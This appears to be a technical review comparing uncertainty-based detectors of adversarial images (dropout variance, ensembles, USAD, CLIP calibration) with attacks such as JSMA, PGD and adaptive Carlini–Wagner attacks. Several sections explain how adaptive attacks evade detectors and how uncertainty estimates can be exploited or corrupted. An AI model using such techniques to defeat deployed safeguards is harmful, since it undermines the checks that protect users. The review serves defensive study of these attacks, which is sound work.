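These results are less useful for judging a working detector, which has no clean original to compare with. A rise in uncertainty helps such a detector only if it takes the image above the usual range for clean images. The ROC-AUC figures avoid this problem, but the per-attack figures cover only the combined detector. The high score for continued BIM on CIFAR-10, for example, must come largely from density, which fell for 98.8% of those images. Feinman and colleagues also trained and tested the logistic regression on images from the same attacks.

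### The re-test and the adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score on its own later in 2017, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They used 30 passes and flagged any image with U above 0.02. On MNIST, this caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images while flagging fewer than 1% of clean ones. The 96% covers both attacks together, so the rate for JSMA alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

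Carlini and Wagner tested the detector with their L2 attack, which changes many pixels, instead of the L0 version that Feinman and colleagues had used. They did not adapt the attack to evade the detector, which caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

An adaptive attack has to both fool the classifier and keep the dropout variance low. Carlini and Wagner first tried a method that had beaten other detectors by treating "attacked" as an eleventh class for the image to avoid. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They concluded that the attack could not balance the two goals because the detector's score depends on probabilities, which vary too much in scale.

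Their next attack searched for an image that the randomised network would assign to the target class whichever units dropout switched off. If all the passes agree on the wrong class, their variance is low, so the attack doesn't need to target the score separately. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

A confident average prediction limits U, just as it limits epistemic uncertainty, because U cannot exceed 1 − ‖average of p‖². If the average probability of the target class is 0.99, U is at most 0.0199, just below the threshold of 0.02.

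Avoiding detection required larger changes to the images. The average L2 distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68 with it, near the point at which people start to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken. They called randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The adaptive images were hard to make because they had to fool many slightly different networks. They also fooled a separately trained dropout network 90% of the time on MNIST.

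Feinman and colleagues' JSMA images had an average L2 distance of 5.00 from their MNIST originals. The adaptive attack evaded detection at a smaller L2 distance, though it targeted a different network and could alter every pixel. Carlini and Wagner did not build an adaptive version of JSMA, so we can't tell from their 98% how many pixels a few-pixel attack would need to change to evade the same detector.

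They also re-tested the density score. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the images from their L2 attack had a higher density than the originals, although the detector relies on attacked images having a lower density. Feinman and colleagues had found lower densities for 92.4% of images from the L0 version of the attack. The results may differ because of the attacks or because the re-test used a different, more accurate classifier. On MNIST, the density score detected the L2 attack, but an adaptive version evaded it at an average distance of 3.81.

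Other methods also detected JSMA easily. In the re-test, a second neural network that used the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of FGSM or JSMA images on CIFAR-10. Against the L2 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They advise researchers not to evaluate a defence with FGSM or JSMA alone, because most defences that detect those two attacks fail against stronger ones.

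### A comparison across four datasets

In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues re-tested eight detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout variance and density. They also used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and any wrong label counted as success. They generated the attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its version of JSMA uses a simpler saliency map than the one Papernot and colleagues described, so the results may not apply exactly to the original attack.

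The table gives the share of successful attacks that the combined detector caught and, in brackets, the share of clean images it wrongly flagged. Pixel Attack is a black-box attack that changes a few pixels and refines those changes by evolutionary search. FGSM and PGD could change each value by up to 64/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
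|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 88.6% (0.3%) | 59.0% (4.3%) | 82.7% (6.7%) | 1.1% (0.3%) |
| Pixel Attack | 91.5% (1.8%) | 61.9% (8.7%) | 80.4% (6.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| DeepFool | 49.0% (0.4%) | 54.0% (1.4%) | 58.5% (7.6%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| FGSM | 53.8% (0.6%) | 35.0% (7.3%) | 46.8% (10.0%) | 4.8% (1.6%) |
| PGD | 49.7% (5.6%) | 92.3% (1.0%) | 61.2% (10.3%) | 80.8% (4.9%) |

JSMA and Pixel Attack choose pixels in completely different ways, but the detector caught similar shares of their images on every dataset. On MNIST and SVHN, both were much easier to detect than the dense attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD was even easier to detect than these two. The detector's density estimate probably explains the PGD result, since continued BIM, which is closely related to PGD, lowered the dropout variance in Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

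The 59% for JSMA on CIFAR-10 is compatible with the original ROC-AUC of 0.915, because ROC-AUC also counts thresholds that reject many clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the detector flagged almost no images under three of the five attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect that the density score's σ did not suit the dataset. They also think the dropout passes disagreed less on attacked images than on clean ones.

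A separate copy of the detector was trained for each attack, using images from that attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming could not do this, so the setup favours the detector.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also included their own detector, SFAD, in the comparison. It trains extra classifiers that can withhold a prediction, and it rejects an image if their uncertainty is too high, their top probability is too low, or their prediction differs from the original network's. SFAD trains only on clean images.

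| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Pixel Attack | 100.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| DeepFool | 99.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 72.3% |
| FGSM | 98.7% | 67.9% | 81.3% | 50.1% |
| PGD | 70.2% | 29.5% | 24.1% | 7.6% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 10.8% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 16.4% |

SFAD detected at least 95% of JSMA images on every dataset. PGD was always the hardest attack in the table to detect, and on Tiny-ImageNet SFAD flagged PGD images less often than clean ones. SFAD combines tests for uncertainty, low confidence and disagreement between classifiers, so these results don't isolate the contribution of uncertainty.

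### Detection rates and the best available attack

SFAD's Tiny-ImageNet results show that a detector can catch nearly all successful images from one attack and still provide little security. JSMA and PGD each reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to below 0.5%. SFAD let through only 0.5% of successful JSMA images but 92.4% of successful PGD images. An attacker who could use either would choose PGD, so SFAD would lower the attacker's success rate by less than a tenth while rejecting 16.4% of clean photographs.

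More generally, the best attack within a given limit succeeds at least as often as any attack researchers have tried within it, so a test with one attack shows only the minimum rate at which a detector can be beaten. On MNIST, for example, the dropout detector missed about 4% of FGSM and JSMA images, 25% of images from a stronger attack that ignored the detector, and 98% of images from an attack that took it into account.

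An attacker who can change only a few pixels can't use PGD, so JSMA's detection rate should be compared with those of other few-pixel attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, SFAD missed 22.8% of successful Pixel Attack images, more than 40 times the share it missed for JSMA, although the two attacks may have changed different numbers of pixels. Pixel Attack used no information about the detector.

A few-pixel attacker could also keep going after the label changes, as the longer BIM run did. In a dense attack, extra steps only require more computation, because the image stays within the same limit. In JSMA, each extra round uses two more of the pixels the attacker is allowed to change. The most useful measurement would therefore be the smallest number of changed pixels that makes the classifier wrong and keeps its uncertainty below the threshold, but none of these experiments measured it.

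### Combining uncertainty with closeness to the training data

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool under L-infinity limits, and the Carlini–Wagner attack under equivalent L2 limits. They did not run JSMA or any other few-pixel attack.

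They use 50 dropout passes and measure uncertainty with variances instead of entropies. If p is the probability of a class in one pass and p̄ is its average over all passes, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right is their aleatoric uncertainty and the second is their epistemic uncertainty, both averaged over the classes. If a class gets a probability of 0.9 in one of two passes and 0.1 in the other, its total uncertainty is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. The epistemic term is proportional to Feinman and colleagues' dropout variance.

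The closeness score comes from a second, smaller network that takes the classifier's last hidden layer as input. Tuna and colleagues trained it on clean, noisy and BIM-attacked images, all labelled with their true classes. If the classifier labels an altered 3 as an 8, the second network should still detect features of a 3 in the hidden layer and give "8" a low probability, a sign that the image may have been attacked.

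The table gives their ROC-AUC results on MNIST at two limits on the change to each pixel. The last column for each limit combines all their scores, including entropy and the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty.

| Attack | 0.12: epistemic | Aleatoric | Closeness | All | 0.30: epistemic | Aleatoric | Closeness | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
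| BIM | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Neither kind of uncertainty was consistently better at detecting attacks, and both became much less useful against BIM and PGD at the larger limit. When Tuna and colleagues raised the limit for one image, both uncertainties peaked around the point where the label changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong answer. DeepFool stops once the label changes, and uncertainty detected it about equally well at both limits. JSMA also stops at that point, so it would probably behave more like DeepFool than PGD, but this experiment did not test that.

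The closeness score filled the gap at the larger limit but did badly at the smaller one, because many attacks failed there and the two networks still agreed on the correct label. Tuna and colleagues included those failed attacks when calculating ROC-AUC, so their figures partly measure how well the detector spots harmless alterations.

Tuna and colleagues report scores of up to 99% "regardless of the attack algorithm". Their results for FGSM on CIFAR-10 don't support that, since the combination reached only 0.71 and 0.72 at limits of 0.02 and 0.04. BIM and PGD attacks may also have been easy to detect with the closeness score because it was trained on BIM images. They did not try an adaptive attack.

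### Testing batches of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) describes a detector tested against sparse-PGD, a much stronger few-pixel attack than JSMA. The detector checks whether a batch of images, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean images. Although the paper calls it uncertainty-aware, the detector doesn't estimate epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty as defined in this report.

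USAD compares two properties of the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer, known as features:

- **Spread.** A similarity function gives 1 for two images with identical features and nearly 0 for two with very different ones. The spread of a batch is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 and a new batch has 0.5, their spreads are 0.3 and 0.5.
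- **Sensitivity to noise.** USAD adds faint random noise to each image 200 times and records how its features vary together. It then compares these patterns of variation between the two sets.

The test combines the two differences into one number, allowing for the correlation between them. To set the threshold, it pools the clean and new images, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the number, repeating this 100 times. If the new batch is clean, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

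On CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of sparse-PGD images, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. Each batch held 50 images, all attacked. Even changing 10 pixels therefore altered an ordinary classifier's features enough for USAD to detect the attack, at least with 50 examples.

An attacker might send only a few altered images among many ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on such mixed batches of 50 images, using dense PGD. At a limit of 4/255, USAD flagged 90% of batches with 20 attacked images, but 35% of those with 10. At a limit of 8/255, it flagged 5% of batches with one attacked image, which is no more than the false-alarm rate allows for clean batches. They did not repeat the test with sparse-PGD. The defender also can't be certain which images in a flagged batch to reject, so these results are not comparable with the success rate of an attack on a classifier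 that can decline individual images.

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive versions of dense attacks, but not of Sparse-PGD. Their adaptive PGD attack was designed to fool the classifier and reduce USAD's test statistic at the same time, but USAD still flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 and every batch of 30 or more. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 from an adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack, which ran for 200 steps on each image.

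## Measurements of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on attacked images

An attack designed only to change the label can raise or lower a classifier's uncertainty. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that FGSM, a single-step dense attack, raised uncertainty in four kinds of Bayesian network. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that multi-step dense attacks lowered the total uncertainty of an image-text model on most of 16 datasets. The difference probably comes largely from how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary. Neither study tested JSMA or any other attack that changes only a few pixels.

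### Uncertainty after a single step

Rawat and colleagues trained their four networks on MNIST, each with a different method. Bayes by Backprop and probabilistic backpropagation both store a mean and a spread for each weight but fit them differently. The third method allows correlations between weights within a layer, and the fourth is Monte Carlo dropout. Each prediction was the average of 100 random draws. FGSM used the gradient of the loss on that average prediction, which avoided one of the errors that Feng and colleagues later found in other tests of Bayesian networks.

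The study measured total uncertainty with the entropy of the average prediction and epistemic uncertainty with the mutual information. It also used the variation ratio, which is the share of draws whose label differs from the most common one. If a digit is labeled 4 in 70 of 100 draws, the variation ratio is 0.3.

All three measures rose as the attack grew stronger, while accuracy fell quickly. They also rose when the altered images came from a separate, ordinary network. Rawat and colleagues did not report aleatoric uncertainty, which is the difference between the first two measures. Because both measures rose, we can't tell from their rise alone whether aleatoric uncertainty rose or fell.

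All three uncertainty measures also rose with the strength of random noise, much as they did under attack, although accuracy fell more slowly. Rawat and colleagues concluded that the networks may treat attacked images as images far from the training data. A detector that uses an uncertainty threshold would therefore also reject noisy digits, including some that the network still classifies correctly.

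Some of the comparisons used very large changes to the images. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the digit, so high uncertainty at that strength is weak evidence about subtler attacks. The networks were also confident about some meaningless images. The one trained with probabilistic backpropagation made confident predictions for two kinds of random noise.

Schweighofer and colleagues tested FGSM on colour photographs in 2024, using ensembles of ten separately trained networks. They attacked one network in each ensemble, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. They then compared the test images that this network had classified correctly with the attacked versions that fooled it. Leaving out failed attacks makes the detection score easier to interpret, because changes that didn't fool the network can't affect it.

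The attacked network's own entropy rose under FGSM, and the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction appeared to rise more. Total and aleatoric uncertainty, calculated over the whole ensemble, separated attacked images from clean ones best by ROC-AUC, while epistemic uncertainty did worse. The results were similar for photographs from unfamiliar datasets, where an epistemic measure performed best in only one of 16 pairs of datasets.

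### Longer attacks and disagreement within an ensemble

The measures ranked differently under PGD, which takes many steps. Epistemic measures now detected the attack best, and the attacked network's own entropy did worse than random. With the same limit of 8/255, that network became more confident on attacked images than on clean ones, so its entropy fell. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction still rose slightly.

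For example, suppose ten networks classify images into two classes, and all ten give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean image. The attack targets the first network, and the other nine become slightly less confident because attacks partly transfer.

| State of the image | Correct class, first network | Correct class, other nine | First network's entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
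|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Attack ends at the first network's boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.362 | 0.043 | 0.405 |
| Attack continues | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.486 |
| Attack fools all ten | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |

When the attack ends at the boundary, the first network's prediction is uncertain but does not strongly contradict the others, so most of the increase is aleatoric under the formula. When the attack continues, the first network's prediction becomes confident and contradicts the other nine. Its own entropy falls almost to zero, while epistemic uncertainty rises more than fourfold. This matches the order of the measures in the FGSM and PGD experiments.

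In the third row, the ensemble's average prediction is still correct, with a probability of 0.81, so this image would not have fooled a system that predicts with the average. Detecting the attack through disagreement is therefore most useful to a system that predicts with one network and uses the others as a check.

An attack on the average could produce the last row, where all the measures are low. Schweighofer and colleagues did not run one but expected similar results, because attacks transfer well between similar networks. The example is a reason to doubt this, because the epistemic signal depends on the attack failing to transfer fully. In Feng and colleagues' 2024 tests, PGD targeted the average, and the Bayesian methods that needed less computation often ranked attacked images as more certain than clean ones. However, those tests used other kinds of Bayesian network, so the results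 may not apply to ensembles of separately trained networks.

Schweighofer and colleagues also treated low uncertainty, rather than the usual high uncertainty, as the sign of an attack. The attacked network's own entropy then became the best detector of PGD attacks. They didn't consider this a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack makes the network overconfident. An attacker could instead keep the network's entropy on the altered image close to its entropy on the original.

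On unattacked images, Schweighofer and colleagues rejected up to half of a network's predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest. This average was 87.5% when they ranked predictions by the network's own entropy and 88.1% when they used the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, compared with a baseline of 79.7%. A developer who tested only on clean images would therefore have little reason to prefer one measure to the other, although PGD affects them in opposite ways.

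### Lower uncertainty in an image-text model

CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picking the closest match, so its labels can include classes it wasn't trained to recognise. Lu and colleagues attacked it with PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. The first two attacks ran for 100 steps.

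CLIP's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 64.5% to 3.5% under PGD, 4.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.5% under AutoAttack. The entropy of its predictions also fell on most datasets under each attack, so the model was usually more certain even though nearly all its answers were wrong. This entropy measures the total uncertainty of a single network, so the result doesn't show how disagreement within an ensemble would change under attack.

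To split uncertainty without an ensemble, Lu and colleagues treat CLIP's similarity scores as evidence for each class. For class k, the evidence is

αₖ = exp((sₖ + 1) / τ)

where sₖ is the similarity between the image and the text for that class, from −1 to 1, and τ sets the scale. These values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. When the total evidence α₀ is large, the lists drawn from it are nearly identical.

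Their aleatoric measure is the average entropy of those lists. Their epistemic measure for C classes is

C / (α₀ + C)

With ten classes, the measure of epistemic uncertainty is 0.1 when the total evidence α₀ is 90 and 0.5 when α₀ is 10. It cannot exceed 0.5, because the evidence for each class is at least 1 and α₀ is therefore at least 10. It measures how little evidence one network assigns to an image, so it is not comparable with disagreement among several networks. The epistemic and aleatoric measures also don't add up to the total entropy.

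Lu and colleagues report that attacks distorted both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They calculate aleatoric uncertainty with τ = 0.01 and say that it coincides with total entropy at this setting, so it should fall whenever total entropy falls. Epistemic uncertainty could fall or rise, depending on how the attack changes the evidence. It falls when an attack adds evidence by raising the wrong class's similarity, and rises when an attack removes evidence by mainly reducing the correct class's similarity.

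The choice of scale, τ, complicates the comparison because it can change how the epistemic measure ranks images. Lu and colleagues use τ = 0.07 for this measure because at 0.01 it is almost zero for every image, and they argue that changing the scale doesn't affect the order. But suppose one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 to two classes, and another has 0.28 to both. The first has 3.7 times as much total evidence at τ = 0.01, while the second has 1.4 times as much at τ = 0.07, so their ranking reverses.

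### Training CLIP to keep its uncertainty

Lu and colleagues then retrained CLIP's image network on Tiny-ImageNet photographs attacked with a short version of PGD. Their method, UCAT, combines the usual loss on attacked images with a penalty for any difference in evidence between an attacked image and its clean original. The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets.

| Retraining | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
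|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Usual loss on attacked images | 43.8% | 29.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% |
| The same, with matching of softmax probabilities | 45.0% | 30.1% | 29.6% | 29.1% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

UCAT reduced the fall in entropy under attack and made the order of clean and attacked images more consistent. Its penalty is zero when the clean and attacked images have the same evidence, so it pushes their uncertainties closer together. It doesn't directly reward the higher uncertainty on attacked images that a detector needs.

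Most of the robustness came from training on attacked images, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 28.7% with the usual loss alone. Matching the evidence added another 1.9 percentage points. It raised clean accuracy more, by 10.4 points over the usual loss alone, but clean accuracy was still 10.3 points below the original model's.

UCAT also has some failures that the averages don't show. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the usual loss alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's representations of such images are poor to begin with, so preserving them helps little.

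### Why uncertainty rises and then falls

For a network with two classes, entropy depends only on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the other's. Entropy is low when the margin is large and positive, reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the margin is zero, and falls again as the wrong class's logit rises above the correct one's.

Networks usually have slightly different decision boundaries. In the next example, an attack lowers the margins of two networks together, and network A's margin is always 4 higher than network B's.

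| Stage | Margin, A | Margin, B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 9 | 5 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Approaching the boundary | 4 | 0 | 0.572 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| Boundary of the average prediction | 2 | −2 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| Just past it | 0 | −4 | 0.572 | 0.392 | 0.180 |
| Far past it | −5 | −9 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.002 |

An attack that stops soon after the label changes leaves total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty far above their clean values, but one that continues can return all three to those values while the image remains misclassified. Feinman and colleagues' 2017 results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, because BIM usually raised dropout variance when it stopped at the label change but rarely did when it continued.

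PGD's loss helps explain why continuing the attack often produces one confident wrong answer instead of doubt among several classes. The loss's derivative weights each class's logit derivative by that class's current probability, so once one wrong class is ahead, further steps mainly raise that class, and its lead grows. The loss itself depends only on the correct class's probability, so an attacker could in principle raise it while the other classes remained tied.

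How far uncertainty can fall under attack also depends on its level beforehand. A well-trained MNIST network is almost certain about most clean digits, so its uncertainty can fall only slightly. CLIP got more than a third of the clean images wrong, and its entropy on some datasets was high before any attack, so its uncertainty could fall much further. This may partly explain why the CLIP results differ from those of Rawat and colleagues.

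The explanation fits FGSM less well, because FGSM takes one step of a fixed size whether or not the label has changed. It follows the slope at the clean image, and by the end of the step that direction may no longer lead towards a confident error. This would explain the higher entropy in the 2017 and 2024 tests. But a single step doesn't guarantee high uncertainty, since one MNIST network was highly confident in its wrong answers on Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM images in 2014.

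### What to expect from JSMA

JSMA stops as soon as the target class has the highest probability, so its images should usually have higher total uncertainty than clean images classified with high confidence. Entropy, which measures this uncertainty, is never less than minus the logarithm of the largest class probability, a standard inequality listed by Schweighofer and colleagues. On a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 0.5 and the entropy is at least 0.693 nats, however many classes there are.

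Suppose the last pair of changed pixels, which moves the image across the decision boundary, raises the target class's logit by g relative to the highest other logit. The target's logit was not ahead before this change, so its final lead is at most g and the target's probability is at most 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The entropy is then at least 0.58 nats if g is 1, 0.37 if g is 2 and 0.04 if g is 5. JSMA images therefore stay uncertain only if the last pair changes the logits modestly.

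This limit is consistent with Wiyatno and Xu's 2018 measurements, in which, after a JSMA attack, a distilled MNIST network's predictions had much lower entropy than an ordinary network's. Because a distilled network has large logits, changing one pair of pixels can switch it from one confident prediction to another.

The inequality doesn't determine how total uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts, because the networks at the boundary may all be undecided or may confidently disagree. In Feinman and colleagues' tests, JSMA raised dropout variance for the great majority of images, which suggests that disagreement usually increases. JSMA plausibly raises aleatoric uncertainty too, but this is an inference from its stopping rule and the results for dense attacks.

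These expectations apply when the attack targets the same prediction used to compute the uncertainty. If JSMA attacks one member of an ensemble, the other members' predictions may barely change, because an image just past one network's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's. In the ten-network example, an attack that stops at the first network's boundary raises epistemic uncertainty by only 0.043 nats, so a detector based on disagreement between members could miss it.

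The number of classes also affects how unusual a boundary image looks. With ten classes and confident predictions on clean images, an entropy of 0.7 nats stands out. Entropy can reach 6.9 nats with ImageNet's thousand classes, and a clean photograph of an ambiguous object can exceed 0.7. An image from a JSMA attack that stopped right at the boundary could therefore have lower entropy than many clean photographs.

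## Attacks that use or target the uncertainty estimate

An attacker who knows a network's weights can differentiate its uncertainty estimate as well as its class outputs. In some experiments, researchers used these derivatives to find images that the network gets wrong. In others, the attack made the estimate itself misleading, sometimes without changing any predicted label. None of these experiments used JSMA or another saliency-map attack, and almost all used dense attacks with an L-infinity limit.

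### Following the gradient of uncertainty

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, replaced the loss in FGSM and BIM with epistemic uncertainty, which they measured with the same dropout variance as in their detection work. They reasoned that uncertainty is high where training data are scarce and a network is more likely to be wrong there.

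For one class with probability p, the derivative of this variance with respect to a pixel is

∂ var(p)/∂xᵢ = 2 × cov(p, ∂p/∂xᵢ)

where the covariance is taken over the dropout passes. Suppose that two passes give a class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A pixel whose derivative is +1 in both passes raises the average probability but leaves the variance alone. A pixel with +1 in the first pass and −1 in the second leaves the average alone but pushes the passes apart. A saliency map of the average prediction would therefore favour the first pixel, and the gradient of uncertainty would favour the second.

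The gradients of the loss and the uncertainty often have the same sign. For one MNIST digit, the signs agreed on 693 of the 784 pixels, and for another on 639. This makes sense if uncertainty peaks near the decision boundary, because raising it then moves a confidently classified image towards that boundary. The uncertainty attack doesn't need the image's true label.

The hybrid attack adds the two signs at every step of BIM. The table gives the share of correctly classified test images whose label each attack changed. Each pixel could change by at most 0.15 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. The paper lists the CIFAR-10 limit as 0.2/255, a fifth of one brightness level, which would be unusually small.

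| Attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 47.34% | 59.40% | 70.83% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.80% | 62.73% | 69.76% |
| BIM, loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| BIM, uncertainty | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
| BIM, hybrid | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

Uncertainty alone worked about as well as the loss, so its gradient clearly contains information an attacker can use. The evidence that it adds something to the loss is weaker. Where the signs of the two gradients agree, the hybrid attack moves a pixel twice as far per step as the loss-only attack, and where they disagree it doesn't move the pixel. The attacks had only five or ten steps, so longer steps might explain some of the improvement. On one digit that Tuna and colleagues followed closely, the hybrid changed the label after two steps and the other attacks after four, which is what doubling the step length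 would produce. They did not run a loss-only attack with steps twice as long. The hybrid also needs 50 dropout passes at every step, and an attacker could use that computation to restart PGD from many random points instead.

A classifier with an uncertainty threshold should easily reject an image made by maximising uncertainty. A second version of the uncertainty attack therefore lowers the uncertainty again once the label has changed, much like the two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues later used. Its success rate was lower than the first version's, at 65.13% on MNIST, 71.60% on FashionMNIST and 81.05% on CIFAR-10. Tuna and colleagues explain that uncertainty may peak beyond the decision boundary, so an image that has crossed the boundary but not the peak returns to its original class when the attack starts lowering the uncertainty. Comparing the two versions' success rates suggests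 that this happened to between 5% and 16% of the images that had fooled the classifier.

The uncertainty signal can also come from sources other than dropout. In their work on detection, Tuna and colleagues mention an earlier attack by another group that built a single pattern for all images from a "virtual" epistemic uncertainty read from the network's activations. This attack takes a lot of computation because it has to sum the uncertainty over all the neurons.

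### Reversing attacks that stop near the boundary

Some adversarial images tend to revert to their original class, which could help a defender. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, propose using uncertainty to reverse attacks such as DeepFool, which leave an image close to the decision boundary. They report a worst-case success rate of around 95%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

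The abstract mentions no adaptive attack, so the 95% figure is not evidence that the reversal would work against one. An attacker who knew about the reversal could keep perturbing the image after its label changed, until it was far from the decision boundary.

JSMA images would also be natural candidates for reversal, except where changing the last pair of pixels moves them well past the decision boundary. The DeepFool result doesn't show how often reversal would work on JSMA images.

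### Choosing regions where the classifier is unsure

In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021), Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues use uncertainty to decide where to alter an image. They train a second network to produce a mask that selects which input values may change, and an ordinary dense attack then alters only those values. The training rewards masks that select few values, cover parts of the image where epistemic uncertainty is high, and lead to a high classification loss after the attack. If the classifier has no uncertainty estimate, another small model supplies one.

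A saliency map ranks pixels by their effect on the class outputs, whereas the uncertainty term in the mask's training depends on how the classifier responds to the marked region when the rest of the image is black. The classifier can be uncertain about a region that has little influence on the attacker's target class, or confident about a region that contains influential pixels. Because the training also rewards a high loss, the masks probably include many influential pixels, so the attack's success can't be attributed to uncertainty alone.

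The masks also cover far more input values than JSMA changes. The next table shows the share of input values that a dense attack alters with and without a mask. STL-10 is a set of colour photographs in ten classes. In every row, both the masked and unmasked attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.13% or less.

| Dataset and classifier | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 88.6% | 74.9% |
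| MNIST, Bayesian | 88.8% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| STL-10, ordinary | 43.4% | 28.1% |
| STL-10, Bayesian | 99.4% | 43.9% |

This isn't a few-pixel attack in the sense of an L0 budget, although Dia and colleagues describe it as focusing on "select few pixels". 74.9% of an MNIST image is 587 pixels, while JSMA's original budget was 112, and the penalty on the mask's size discourages large masks without setting a limit. The masks do show that a dense attack can succeed while leaving a good part of an image unchanged. The restriction weakened the attack slightly against stronger defences. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images kept 30.6% accuracy under the full attack and 33.3% under the masked one.

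### Ruining confidence without changing a label

An uncertainty threshold relies on the classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack that reverses this order by making the network less confident about images it classifies correctly and more confident about images it misclassifies. The attack doesn't change any predicted labels, so monitoring the network's accuracy would not reveal it.

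They measured the damage as the network's error rate on its most confident share of images, averaged over all possible share sizes. A ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet would score 3.1% if it ranked its answers perfectly, 24.0% if it ranked them at random and 58.2% if it put every wrong answer first.

In the following tests, the attacker knew the network's weights and could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a limited amount. The VGG16 network measured uncertainty by the variance across ten dropout passes, and the other networks used softmax probabilities.

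| Classifier | Clean | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of five | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| VGG16 with dropout | 11.2% | 36.2% | 56.6% |

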